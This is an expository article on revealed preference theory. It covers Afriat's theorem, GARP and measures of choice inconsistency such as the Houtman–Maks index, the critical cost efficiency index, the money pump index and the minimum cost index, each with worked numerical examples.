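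The paper proves the result for the original weak and strong axioms. For the versions that allow ties, the result holds only if every bundle contains some of every good. It gives an example with three purchases, each missing at least one good. The prices meet the condition and no two purchases conflict, but the record violates GARP through a cycle of one strict revealed preference and two ties.

If the condition fails, a consumer can pass the pairwise test without maximising any utility function. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) warn that an observer using Varian's methods for recovering preferences may then learn too little about what the consumer prefers.

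### Afriat's theorem

A consumer who maximises a utility function and always wants a little more of something cannot produce a forbidden loop. The converse is much less obvious. A record might be free of forbidden loops and still be impossible to explain, for example because the only rankings that fit the purchases are absurd everywhere else. Afriat proved that this never happens. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following statements are equivalent:

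- Some utility function that satisfies local non-satiation rationalises the record.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- Each observation i can have a score ui and a positive multiplier λi such that uj ≤ ui + λi(pi·xj − pi·xi) for every pair of observations i and j.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

The inequalities in the third statement are the *Afriat inequalities*. The score ui is the utility of the bundle bought on trip i, and the multiplier λi is roughly what an extra pound was worth on that trip. The expression in brackets is what xj would have cost on trip i minus what the agent spent. If xj would have cost £4 more than the agent spent, its score can exceed ui by at most 4λi. If it would have cost £3 less, its score must be at least 3λi below ui.

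The three purchases violate GARP, so they have no such scores. But without observation 2, the only remaining arrow runs from 3 to 1, and the record passes. On trip 1 the consumer spent 11, and x3 would have cost 15. On trip 3 the consumer spent 15, and x1 would have cost 12. The inequalities are therefore:

- u3 ≤ u1 + 4λ1
- u1 ≤ u3 − 3λ3

The scores u1 = 0 and u3 = 3 satisfy both when each multiplier is 1, since 3 ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ 0. Afriat's construction turns these numbers into a utility function. For any bundle x, each observation sets an upper limit on its utility, equal to ui + λi(pi·x − pi·xi), and the utility of x is the lowest of these limits. Here that gives:

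U(x) = min(p1·x − 11, p3·x − 12)

At x1, both expressions equal 0, so U(x1) = 0. At x3, they equal 4 and 3, so U(x3) = 3. Any bundle affordable on trip 1 cost at most 11, which makes the first expression at most 0, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than x1. Any bundle affordable on trip 3 cost at most 15, which makes the second expression at most 3, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than x3. U therefore rationalises both choices. It is also strictly increasing, because prices are positive and a larger bundle always costs more.

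### How the proof works

The same construction works for any record with suitable scores and multipliers, so the hard part of the theorem is showing that every record satisfying GARP has them. Fostel and colleagues give a short argument for records with no exact ties, which also shows how to find the scores and multipliers.

If every observation had a strict arrow leading out, following the arrows would produce a forbidden loop. So in a record that satisfies GARP, at least one observation has none, which means every other bundle was too expensive when the agent bought that one. We set this observation aside, find scores and multipliers for the rest, and then put it back. We give it a score low enough to stay within the limits that the other observations place on it, and a multiplier large enough that their scores stay within the limits it places on them. A large enough multiplier always exists,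 because the other bundles all cost more, so raising the multiplier raises all of those limits. We handle the rest the same way, setting aside one observation at a time until a single purchase is left, for which any score will do.

In the example, observation 1 has no arrow leading out, so we start with observation 3 and set u3 = 3 and λ3 = 1. The limit on u1 is then 3 − 3 = 0, so we set u1 = 0. To keep x3 within the limit set by observation 1, λ1 must be at least 3/4, so we set λ1 = 1. With all three purchases, the recipe fails at the first step because every observation has a strict arrow leading out.

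An exact tie occurs when xj would have cost exactly what the agent spent on the trip set aside. The cost difference is then zero, so raising the multiplier has no effect on the limit for xj. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's original proof was correct only when there were no such ties. Varian and Diewert covered the general case, but their proofs are complicated and may require adding several observations at once. Fostel and colleagues still add one at a time. Before setting observation n aside, they find every xj that ties with xn at the prices of trip n. For each other observation i, they then compare how much xj and xn would have cost on trip i, and use the lower of the two as the cost of xj. A chain that reached j through n now goes directly to j, so the smaller problem keeps information that would otherwise be lost. The full procedure takes about n³ steps, or about n² if there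 are no ties.

Their paper also proves the theorem by *linear programming*, the standard technique for optimising under linear inequalities. The Afriat inequalities are linear in the scores and multipliers, so ordinary optimisation software can look for a solution directly, as Diewert proposed in 1973.

### Only the signs matter

Without the multipliers, the inequalities would rule out some records that satisfy GARP. Suppose x2 would have cost 1 more than the agent spent on trip 1, and x1 would have cost 3 less than the agent spent on trip 2. The only arrow runs from 2 to 1, so the record satisfies GARP. But if both multipliers are 1, the inequalities require u2 to be at most 1 above u1 and also at least 3 above it, which is impossible. Raising the multiplier on trip 1 to 4 makes the inequalities solvable, because u2 can then be up to 4 above u1.

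For a given set of multipliers, suitable scores exist exactly when the cost differences, each multiplied by its λ, add up to zero or more around every loop. Afriat's theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that whenever a record satisfies GARP, some choice of multipliers leaves no loop with a negative total. Once the multipliers are known, finding the scores is the same problem as finding the shortest routes on a map. *Revealed preference test and shortest path problem* (Shiozawa, 2016) uses this connection to relate several forms of the test.

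He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, showed that testing consistency alone doesn't require the multipliers. They replace every positive cost difference with n/(n + 1) and every negative one with −1/(n + 1), and leave zeros unchanged. If the record satisfies GARP, any loop that isn't all ties has at least one positive difference and at most n − 1 negative ones. The new values in such a loop therefore sum to at least n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which is above zero, so scores exist with every multiplier equal to 1. If the record violates GARP, the forbidden loop has at least one negative number and no positive ones, so no scores can satisfy the inequalities.

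For purchases 1 and 3, the cost differences of 4 and −3 become 2/3 and −1/3, and scores of 0 and 1/2 work. These scores show that the record is consistent, but they don't fit the original cost differences with multipliers of 1, so constructing a utility function still requires finding suitable multipliers.

By definition, GARP depends only on the signs of the cost differences, that is, on whether one bundle cost more than, less than or the same as another. He and Hu provide a simpler set of inequalities, which they use to calculate the Houtman–Maks index (the largest share of the observations that is consistent) faster. Their result also makes plain that the size of the differences does not affect the verdict, so a consumer who passes up a saving of a penny gets the same result as one who passes up a saving of £300 if the signs match.

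### What a pass leaves open

When a record passes GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits it, but part of that good behaviour comes from Afriat's construction of the function. The fitted function is concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee but hates having some of each, and always spends the whole budget on one or the other. These purchases can satisfy GARP, and Afriat's construction will then produce a function that scores the mixture at least as high as the average of the two. Demetry and colleagues describe concavity and continuity as having no empirical content, since no finite list of purchases can contradict them unless it also contradicts utility maximisation. Polisson and Renou (2016) wrote a new proof of the theorem in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*,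 partly to explain this feature.

Passing GARP does not guarantee that a smooth utility function fits the data. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a consumer who buys the same mixed bundle at two different sets of relative prices can satisfy GARP, but any utility function that fits those choices must have a kink at that bundle. A smooth function would have only one rate of exchange between the goods there, so it could not match both sets of prices.

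Many utility functions fit the same record, and they can disagree about which bundles are better. In the two-purchase example, λ1 can be any number from 3/4 upwards. Changing it from 1 to 10 gives another function that rationalises both choices:

V(x) = min(10(p1·x − 11), p3·x − 12)

The two purchases give no reason to choose U over V, but the two functions disagree about whether five units of good 1 are better than three units of good 3. U assigns these bundles −2 and −3 respectively, so it ranks the five units of good 1 higher. V assigns them −10 and −3, which reverses the ranking.

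Fitted functions can differ even in how they rank the purchased bundles. Fostel and colleagues consider a record in which, at each purchase, the consumer could not afford any of the other observed bundles. There are no arrows, so GARP holds automatically. An observer can then choose scores and multipliers that make the fitted function rank the observed bundles in any order. Fostel and colleagues caution readers "against imputing too much meaning" to the function. It is one way of summarising the purchases, and a pass is no evidence that the consumer had it in mind.

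Some conclusions hold for every utility function that fits the data, as long as more is always better. With purchases 1 and 3, x3 is better than x1. Three units each of goods 1 and 2 would have cost 9 on trip 1, when the consumer spent 11, so that bundle is worse than x1 and therefore worse than x3. The comparison with x3 depends on the chain through x1, because the bundle would have cost 18 on trip 3, more than the consumer spent. Other comparisons remain open. For example, three units of good 3 could be better or worse than x1, because they would have been too expensive on trip 1 and contain neither of the other goods in x1.

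The same reasoning limits what the consumer can buy next without contradicting the earlier purchases, and Varian used it to forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. Suppose the consumer returns to the prices of trip 1 with 15 to spend, which would buy 3.75 units of good 3. The same 15 would also buy x3, so choosing the 3.75 units would imply that the consumer finds them at least as good as x3. But on trip 3 the consumer spent 15 on x3 when 3.75 units of good 3 would have cost only 11.25, which implies that the consumer strictly prefers x3. A consistent consumer will therefore not spend the whole 15 on good 3, but could spend it all on good 1 or all on good 2.

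## Counting violations: pairs, cycles and removals

Few real records pass. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, tells doctoral students that GARP is "almost always violated" in actual data, because one slip is enough to fail a record of any length. The verdict alone can't separate a shopper who slipped once in fifty trips from one who shopped at random. Counting the violations ought to help, but economists count several different things. Kader's three purchases already give five answers:

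| What to count | Three purchases |
|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 5 of 6 |
| Loops between two purchases | 2 |
| Loops of any length | 3 |
| Purchases on at least one loop | 3 of 3 |
| Purchases to drop so that the rest are consistent | 1 of 3 |

Going by the pairs, this consumer is almost as inconsistent as anyone could be. Going by the removals, they had one bad day.

### Violating pairs

Each violating pair (i, j) that the matrix test finds corresponds to a strict arrow from j to i that lies on a loop. All five arrows in the example are strict and lie on loops, so there are five violating pairs. The sixth ordered pair, (3, 1), is not a violation because there is no arrow from 1 to 3.

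Ribeiro (2023), in *Comparative Rationality*, attributes this count to the economists James Swofford and Gerald Whitney, who used it in the 1980s, and to Melissa Famulari, who used it in 1995. The version in Dean's notes is a proportion because longer records contain many more ordered pairs: three purchases form six, and fifty form 2,450. The proportion is easy to calculate, works for any kind of record, and equals zero exactly when the record is consistent.

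The proportion of pairs that are violations depends on how pairs are counted. Five of the six ordered pairs in the example are violations, but if (1, 3) and (3, 1) count as one pair, all three pairs contain a violation and the proportion is 100 per cent. For choices from menus, the pairs usually consist of options rather than observations, which changes the proportion again.

### Loops, and why nobody lists them all

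The three purchases contain three loops: 1→2→1, 2→3→2 and 1→2→3→1. Loops that differ only in their starting point count as the same loop, but direction matters, so 1→3→2→1 would be a different loop from 1→2→3→1. It is missing only because no arrow runs from 1 to 3.

The number of possible loops of length k among n observations is the number of ways to choose k observations multiplied by (k − 1)!, the number of orders in which a loop can visit them. Three observations allow three loops of length two and two of length three. For 25 observations, Kader calculates more than 1.18 trillion possible loops of length 10. A computer checking a million loops a second would need nearly two weeks to check these, and about 20 billion years to check the loops that pass through all 25 observations.

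Most possible loops are missing at least one arrow, but an erratic consumer's record can still contain far too many complete loops to list. Counting them without listing them is no easier in general. Nobody has found a fast counting method that works for every network of arrows, and Kader cites a 1979 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant which implies that such a method would also quickly solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.

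Counting only short loops is practical, since 25 observations allow just 80,800 possible loops of length two, three or four. In the supermarket data that Kader analyses, 396 of 494 households violated GARP, and all but one of those 396 had a loop of length two. However, a consumer with no short loops can still violate GARP. The consumer in the Keiding and Tvede example did so without a loop of length two.

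### Circular triads

When someone has compared every pair of options and never declared a tie, a formula can replace the search. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published it in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940). It gives the number of *circular triads*, which are sets of three options chosen in a loop, with a chosen over b, b over c, and c over a.

With n options there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 groups of three. In any group that isn't circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with a wins in total does this in a(a−1)/2 groups, one for each pair of options that it beat. Subtracting those groups leaves the circular ones:

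circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − the sum of a(a−1)/2 over all options

Suppose a woman chooses between each pair of five drinks. Nine of her ten choices fit the ranking tea, coffee, cocoa, juice, water, but in the tenth she chooses water over tea.

| Drink | Wins (a) | a(a−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 3 |
| Coffee | 3 | 3 |
| Cocoa | 2 | 1 |
| Juice | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 1 | 0 |

Five options form ten groups of three. Seven of these are transitive, so the other three are circular triads. Each circular triad contains tea, water and one of the other drinks.

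The number of triads is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even, which comes to 5 for five options. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistence* is 1 minus the number of triads divided by this maximum. It runs from 1 for a perfect ranking down to 0. The woman scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

When a person has compared every pair of options, checking every group of three is enough to detect any inconsistency. Suppose they chose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over a. They must also have compared a with c. If they chose a, then a, c and d form a circular triad, and if they chose c, then a, b and c do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a circular triad, so a complete set of comparisons with no circular triads always fits a single ranking.

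### One slip, many violations

A coefficient of 0.4 looks bad for someone who made one odd choice in ten. If her odd choice had instead been water over juice, the two drinks at the bottom of her ranking, it would have created no triads, only a slightly different ranking. Reversing the choice between the top and bottom options in a ranking of n creates n − 2 triads. The count therefore depends on how far apart the two options are in the ranking, as well as on how often she makes an odd choice.

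Choices from larger menus make the problem worse, because each choice creates several arrows. Dean gives an example with four options:

- a from {a, b, c, d}
- b from {b, c, d}
- c from {c, d}
- d from {a, b, c, d}

Without the last choice, the record is consistent and gives the ranking a, b, c, d. The last choice puts d above the other three options, so all six pairs are now in violation. For example, the agent chose b over c directly, but also chose c over d and d over b, so a chain leads back from c to b. With ten options, nine consistent choices of this kind and one slip would put all 45 pairs in violation.

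Once every pair is in violation, a pair count can't reflect further mistakes. If the agent then takes c from the full menu, the share of pairs in violation stays at 100 per cent, even though the record has got worse.

Counting loops doesn't solve this either. The four choices contain seven loops, one for each way of going from d through one or more of a, b and c, in that order, and back to d. All seven depend on the one choice of d.

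### Loops that force other loops

The design of an experiment can also inflate a count. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, and the experimenter then offers all three. Any choice from the full menu reverses an earlier one, so it adds a loop of length two. The count rises from one loop to two, but we learn nothing about the person from the second loop, because no choice could have avoided it.

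Ribeiro describes Peter Caradonna's 2019 proposal to leave out such unavoidable loops. The analyst counts only the smallest set of loops that accounts for all the rest. In the drinks example, that set contains one loop.

Caradonna returned to the idea in a 2026 working paper, *The inconsistency rank*. According to Kader, it proposes counting the loops in a basis, a collection of independent loops from which the others follow, so as not to count forced loops twice. *The Implications of Experimental Design for Choice Data* (2022) proves that, for finite records, all maximal collections of independent loops have the same size, so the count doesn't depend on which one the analyst picks.

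Kader also reports the 2026 paper's result that if the set of menus is rich enough, any loop longer than three implies that a shorter one exists. Caradonna, in *How Strong is the Weak Axiom*, identifies exactly which sets of menus make the weak axiom sufficient for consistency. On those menus, a record with no direct reversals cannot contain longer loops.

Independence also has an algebraic sense, which Kader uses to speed up calculations. Loops can be added and subtracted if each is treated as a list of arrows. If all six arrows between three purchases existed, the loop 1, 3, 2, 1 would equal the sum of the three loops of length two, minus the loop 1, 2, 3, 1. Four of the five possible loops would therefore be enough to build the fifth. For n observations, (n − 1)² loops are enough to build all the others, which is 576 when n is 25.

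*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that circular triads are the building blocks of cyclicality in pairwise comparisons. It covers the strength of preferences as well as their direction, and strengths can be partly circular even when the ranking is not. Suppose someone rates tea one point better than coffee, coffee one point better than cocoa, and tea one point better than cocoa. The ranking is consistent, but the points don't add up, since tea should beat cocoa by two. The closest set of scores puts tea two-thirds of a point above coffee and coffee two-thirds above cocoa. Subtracting those scores leaves a loop in which tea beats coffee, coffee beats cocoa and cocoa beats tea, each by a third of a point, even though the original ratings contain no circular triads.

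Counting only algebraically independent loops can still count a single bad choice several times. Six of the seven loops in Dean's example are independent in this sense, because the one bad choice created three arrows.

### The fewest observations to drop

In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed measuring consistency by removing the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent. The share that remains is the *Houtman–Maks index*. Some researchers report the number of observations kept or dropped instead, so a high figure can mean either more consistency or less.

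For the three purchases, dropping purchase 1 leaves the loop between 2 and 3, and dropping purchase 3 leaves the loop between 1 and 2. Only dropping purchase 2 breaks every loop, so the index is 2/3.

A single bad choice has a limited effect on this index. Dropping an observation removes every arrow it created, however many loops those arrows completed, so an otherwise consistent record of n observations never scores below (n − 1)/n. Dean's four choices score 3/4. Adding the further mistake of choosing c from the full menu lowers the score to 3/5, whereas the share of pairs in violation was already at its maximum. The woman with the five drinks scores 9/10.

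Although the index is robust in this way, it does not measure how costly a violation was, and neither does the GARP verdict. It also does not always identify the mistake. In the apples and pears example, dropping either purchase restores consistency, but the two possible remaining records suggest opposite rankings.

The index also leaves out how the discarded choices relate to each other. Suppose two people order from the same café menu on four days. One orders tea, tea, coffee and coffee, and the other orders tea, tea, coffee and cocoa. If we assume no ties, both score 2/4. But two rankings can explain the first person's orders, perhaps one for cold days and one for early mornings, while the second person's orders require three. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proposed counting the rankings needed, and Dean uses a similar pair of records to show that their measure and the Houtman–Maks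 index can disagree.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) use a finer measure, which counts swaps. For each possible ranking, they count the available options ranked above each choice the person made, add up these counts, and then find the ranking with the lowest total. Taking the second-best of four options adds one swap and taking the worst adds three, while the Houtman–Maks index treats each as one bad observation. The lowest total for Dean's four choices is three swaps.

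### Computing the Houtman–Maks index

Finding the fewest observations to drop is easy with three purchases but *NP-hard* in general, meaning that a method guaranteed to be fast on every record could be adapted to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no such method is known.

One of those problems shows why the index is hard to compute. A host wants to invite as many people as possible, but no two guests can be enemies. For each person, we write down a menu containing that person and all their enemies, and record the person as the option chosen. If Ann and Bob are enemies, Ann was chosen when Bob was available and Bob was chosen when Ann was available, so the two observations conflict. If no two people in a group are enemies, their observations don't conflict. The largest consistent set of observations therefore gives the largest possible guest list. A program that could always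 compute the index quickly could also solve the host's problem quickly, and that problem is NP-hard.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved efficiently on ordinary data, and Dean and Daniel Martin found one way to do this in 2011. They treated each contradiction as a set of observations, at least one of which must be removed, and looked for the fewest removals that would take at least one observation from every set. This is a standard problem in operations research, with good software available, and by Dean's account it let them handle records about ten times larger than economists could before.

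More recent methods use *integer programming*, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each observation gets a variable that is 1 if the analyst keeps the observation and 0 otherwise, and the program maximises the number kept, subject to conditions that rule out forbidden loops. In He and Hu's version, every observation also gets a score between 0 and 1. If the analyst keeps observation i, the scores must stay within the limits that i sets in their simplified Afriat inequalities, which omit the multipliers. If the analyst drops i, those limits do not apply.

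With three observations, if the analyst keeps purchase i, any purchase that would have cost less on trip i must score at least 1/4 below purchase i, and any that would have cost more can score at most 3/4 above it. Keeping purchase 1 requires purchase 2 to score at least 1/4 lower, and keeping purchase 2 requires the reverse, so the analyst can't keep both. Purchases 2 and 3 conflict in the same way. The analyst can keep purchases 1 and 3, with scores of 1/4 for purchase 1, 0 for purchase 2 and 1/2 for purchase 3.

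A solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on how many observations can stay. It then fixes the variables one after another and drops a line of search as soon as that line's limit is no better than a solution already found, so it doesn't try every combination. Tighter limits let it drop lines of search sooner.

He and Hu credit a program by Thomas Demuynck and John Rehbeck (2023) with the practical breakthrough, since it solved several classic datasets in under a second each. But the number of variables in that program grows with the square of the number of observations. It also uses large constants to switch off a condition when the analyst drops an observation, and these constants make the limits loose. He and Hu's program needs no such constants, and its number of variables grows in proportion to the number of observations.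 For a record of 1,000 purchases, it has thousands of variables, while Demuynck and Rehbeck's has about a million.

### Which count for which question

An analyst should count removals to tell whether someone slipped a few times or had no stable ranking, because a single slip adds at most one to that count. Violating pairs are more useful for finding which comparisons to distrust, because each pair identifies a choice that other choices contradict. Circular triads suit only complete sets of pairwise comparisons. Each of these counts also needs a benchmark, such as the number of violations that random choices from the same options would produce.

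Loops of length two, called direct loops, matter most when an outsider has to choose for a person based on that person's past choices. Bouacida and Martin (2019) used standard laboratory and field data to test how precisely inconsistent choices can show an outsider what is best for a person, without assuming any theory of that person's mistakes. For most individuals, there was little ambiguity about what to pick. The precision of the guidance was strongly correlated with the number of direct loops in a person's choices and with the share of their loops that were direct.

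Comparing two people is harder, because different counts may rank them differently. Ribeiro proposes a criterion that compares them without first giving each a number. When A and B choose from the same menus, A is at least as rational as B if B's choices contradict each other on every collection of menus where A's do.

In Ribeiro's example, a group of friends choose between three beers, a, b and c. One of them, here called Umar, has no favourite when all three are on offer and says he would take any of them.

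| | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | Violating pairs | Menus to drop | Contradictory collections, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a | a | c | c | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sam | a | b | c | c | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Tess | a | a | b | c | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Umar | any | a | b | c | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Ruth's only contradiction is that she takes a from the full menu but c when choosing between a and c. Sam and Tess have the same contradiction and one more each, so Ruth is more rational than either. Sam also takes b over a, although he takes a from the full menu, and Tess's choices between pairs form a cycle. Neither of these extra contradictions includes the other, so the criterion doesn't rank Sam against Tess. Umar contradicts himself on every collection of menus where any of the others do, so he is the least rational of the four.

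The Houtman–Maks index is the same for Ruth, Sam and Tess, since removing one menu is enough to make each person's choices consistent. The pair count ranks Umar ahead of both Sam and Tess. (Ribeiro lists four violating pairs for Sam, but the definition gives five, because Sam took c over b while a chain runs from b through a to c.) The last column does agree with the criterion. It gives the number of contradictory collections among the 15 that the four menus can form. Dividing by 15 gives what Ribeiro calls the *probability index*, the chance that a randomly drawn collection contains a contradiction. The average number of menus to drop across all the collections also agrees with the criterion.

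The criterion can also be read in terms of prediction. Suppose an observer sees some of a person's choices and forecasts the rest by assuming that the person has a stable ranking. Ribeiro proves that person A is at least as rational as person B exactly when, whichever choices the observer starts from, every forecast that fails for A also fails for B.

Ribeiro tried the criterion on data from a choice experiment in Paris. The criterion leaves some people unranked, but every existing index he examined disagreed with at least 20 per cent of the comparisons the criterion did make. The Houtman–Maks index sorted the participants into only 6 levels of rationality, while the averaged version distinguished 64.

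## Weighing violations by what they cost

Every count in the previous section gives a contradiction over a penny the same weight as one over half the budget. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) illustrates the problem with two shoppers who each make two trips and spend $10 on two goods each time. On the first trip, each good costs $2. On the second trip, the first good costs $3 and the second good costs $1.

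| | Bought on trip 1 | Bought on trip 2 | Cost of the trip 2 bundle on trip 1 | Cost of the trip 1 bundle on trip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopper A** | (1, 4) | (3, 1) | $8 | $7 |
| **Shopper B** | (2, 3) | (3, 1) | $8 | $9 |

Each shopper has two violating pairs and one loop, and dropping one purchase would remove the violations. But A passed up savings of $2 and $3, while B passed up savings of $2 and $1. Economists can turn such savings into a score in several ways, and the scores can conflict.

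### The critical cost efficiency index

In 1973, Afriat proposed disregarding small savings. The observer picks a fraction e between 0 and 1 and draws an arrow from i to j only if xj would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent on trip i. At e = 0.9, an alternative counts as affordable only if it was at least 10 per cent cheaper than the chosen bundle. Lowering e removes arrows, and the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) is the highest e at which no forbidden loop remains.

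For each arrow in Kader's three purchases, the table shows the saving that the consumer passed up and the value of e below which the arrow disappears.

| Arrow | Saving passed up | Cost of the alternative ÷ spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 3 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| 2 → 1 | 2 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| 3 → 1 | 3 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| 3 → 2 | 2 | 13/15 = 0.87 |

As e falls from 1, the arrow from 2 to 3 disappears first. Two of the three loops include it, so only the loop between 1 and 2 remains. That loop lasts until e drops below 7/9, when the arrow from 2 to 1 disappears. The CCEI is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. (At exactly 7/9 the arrow from 2 to 1 is a tie and the loop is still forbidden, so strictly speaking the index is the limit of the values that work.)

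Each loop breaks at its weakest link, the arrow with the smallest percentage saving. The CCEI depends on a single arrow in the whole record, the weakest link of the last loop to break. Shopper A has a CCEI of 0.8 and shopper B has a CCEI of 0.9.

The CCEI is easy to compute. Researchers usually run the GARP test at e = 0.5, use the result to decide which half of the range contains the index, and repeat the test at the midpoint of that half. Twenty tests narrow the index down to within about a millionth. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains how to find the exact value. The test result can change only where e passes one of the ratios in the last column of the table, and a record of n observations has at most n² such ratios, so researchers need to search only among those.

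### Varian's index

The CCEI shrinks every budget by the same fraction, even if only one purchase causes the violations. In 1990 Varian proposed a separate fraction for each observation. For the three purchases, the smallest adjustment is (1, 7/9, 1), again as a limit. Every loop passes through purchase 2, and shrinking its budget to just under 7/9 of its original size removes both arrows out of it, so the other two budgets can stay as they are. The main alternative, (8/11, 8/9, 1), also breaks all the loops but needs a larger total adjustment.

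Comparing people requires combining this list of fractions into one number, which can be done in many ways. Averaging the shortfalls from 1 gives 0.074 here. Using the largest shortfall instead makes Varian's index equal to 1 minus the CCEI. The Houtman–Maks index also fits this scheme, because dropping an observation is the same as shrinking its budget until it has no arrows left.

Averages of this kind are much harder to compute than the CCEI, because the observer has to work out which budgets to shrink as well as how far. The integer programs by Demuynck and Rehbeck that made the Houtman–Maks index practical can also compute the average version of Varian's index.

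### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure a loop by how much money a trader could make from it. On trip 1 the trader sells the consumer x1 for 11 and buys x2 at the shop for 8. On trip 2 the trader sells the consumer x2 for 9 and buys x1 for 7. The trader ends up with the same goods as at the start and 5 more in cash, and the consumer has bought the same bundles at the same prices as they would have without the trader.

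The *money pump index* of a loop is the trader's gain divided by what the consumer spent on the purchases in it. For the three loops, this gives:

- 1, 2, 1: (3 + 2)/(11 + 9) = 0.25
- 2, 3, 2: (1 + 2)/(9 + 15) = 0.125
- 1, 2, 3, 1: (3 + 1 + 3)/(11 + 9 + 15) = 0.20

Echenique and colleagues score a whole record by taking the mean or the median over all its loops, which here is 0.19 or 0.20. They use the fictional trader only to measure the violation, and they take no position on whether real traders exploit such people.

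### The minimum cost index

Dean and Martin start from the Houtman–Maks index but remove individual comparisons instead of whole observations. The cost of removing a comparison is the money the agent could have saved, so disregarding a choice that wasted £100 adds far more to the total than disregarding one that wasted a penny. The *minimum cost index* is the lowest total cost of breaking every loop, divided by total spending.

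In the example, removing the arrow from 2 to 1 costs 2, and removing the one from 2 to 3 costs 1. Removing both breaks all three loops, and no cheaper set of removals does. The index is 3/35, or about 0.086. Shoppers A and B score 0.10 and 0.05.

Finding the cheapest set of comparisons to remove is NP-hard. Dean and Martin use the method described earlier for the Houtman–Maks index, but attach a cost to each comparison. Their program could handle about 720 choices in a reasonable time.

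### When the measures disagree

The measures differ in how they combine the savings:

| Measure | Three purchases | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.78 | The weakest link of the longest-lasting loop |
| Varian's index | (1, 0.78, 1) | How many budgets need shrinking, and how far |
| Mean money pump index | 0.19 | Every saving in a loop, averaged over loops |
| Minimum cost index | 0.086 | The cheapest links that break all the loops, added up |

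For the CCEI and the entries in Varian's list, higher numbers mean more consistency. For the other two, lower numbers do.

Suppose the woman who bought the apples and pears makes 48 more purchases at £3 each, all consistent with one another and with the first two. Her CCEI stays at 2/3, because the contradiction between the first two purchases still sets it. Her money pump index stays at 1/3, because she still has only one loop. Her minimum cost index falls from 1/6 to 1/150. The CCEI shows how bad her worst contradiction was, but it is a poor guide to how she usually shops.

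Two measures can also rank the same pair of people in opposite orders. Suppose Nadia and Owen each buy a bag of apples for £10 one week and a bag of pears for £10 the next. They face different prices for the bag they leave behind:

| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Price of pears in week 1 | £9 | £8 |
| Price of apples in week 2 | £2 | £8 |
| CCEI | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Minimum cost index | 0.05 | 0.10 |
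| Money pump index | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Nadia is more consistent than Owen according to the CCEI and the minimum cost index, but less consistent according to the money pump index. Her week 1 purchase passed up only £1, and if that choice was a slip, her preferences may be perfectly consistent. But if she meant both choices, she gave up £9 in total, while Owen gave up only £4.

Longer loops widen this gap. Dean and Martin give the example of a three-step loop in which the agent passes up savings of $10, $10 and 5 cents. The money pump is $20.05, while the minimum cost is 5 cents. They see this as a flaw in the money pump, because a single doubtful choice can create a very large loss. The minimum cost has the opposite flaw, since it would still be 5 cents if the other two savings were $1,000 each.

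On real data the measures mostly agree. Dean and Martin computed five measures for 977 households, including the CCEI, the minimum cost index and the Houtman–Maks index but not the money pump index. Every pair had a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.91. Echenique and colleagues compared the money pump index with 1 minus the CCEI in a different set of supermarket data, and found a correlation of 0.78 for loops of length two, 0.63 for length three and 0.52 for length four. This decline is expected, because the money pump index adds up the savings from every step in a loop, while the CCEI depends only on the step with the smallest saving.

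### Averaging over loops that nobody can list

The mean money pump is the hardest of these measures to compute exactly. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations for each household, too many to list every loop, so they averaged over only the loops of length two, three and four. In 2013 Smeulders and colleagues proved that computing the exact mean over all loops is NP-hard. They also showed that the highest and lowest values are easy to compute, but these can be far apart. Among the households that violated GARP, the lowest value averaged 0.034 and the highest 0.094.

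Kader estimates the mean by sampling:

1. Put the observations in a random order.
2. Take every run of two or more neighbours in that order and close it into a loop by returning from the last to the first. Add the two-way loop between every pair of observations that are not neighbours. This gives (n − 1)² loops.
3. Keep the loops that violate GARP, and weight each one to correct for how often loops of its length turn up.
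4. Repeat with new random orders, then divide the weighted sum of the money pump indices by the sum of the weights.

The weights matter because short loops appear in more of the orders than long ones. With three observations, all six orders contain every loop of length two, but only three contain the loop 1, 2, 3, 1. Kader therefore gives that loop twice the weight of a shorter one. The order 1, 2, 3 alone gives an estimate of 0.194, and the order 1, 3, 2 gives 0.1875. Combining all six orders gives the exact mean, 0.1917.

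Kader applied the method to the data that Echenique and colleagues used. The mean money pump index, averaged over the 396 households that violated GARP, was 0.0607 with loops of every length and 0.0610 with only loops of length four or less. Kader concludes that leaving out the longer loops introduces almost no bias in data of this kind.

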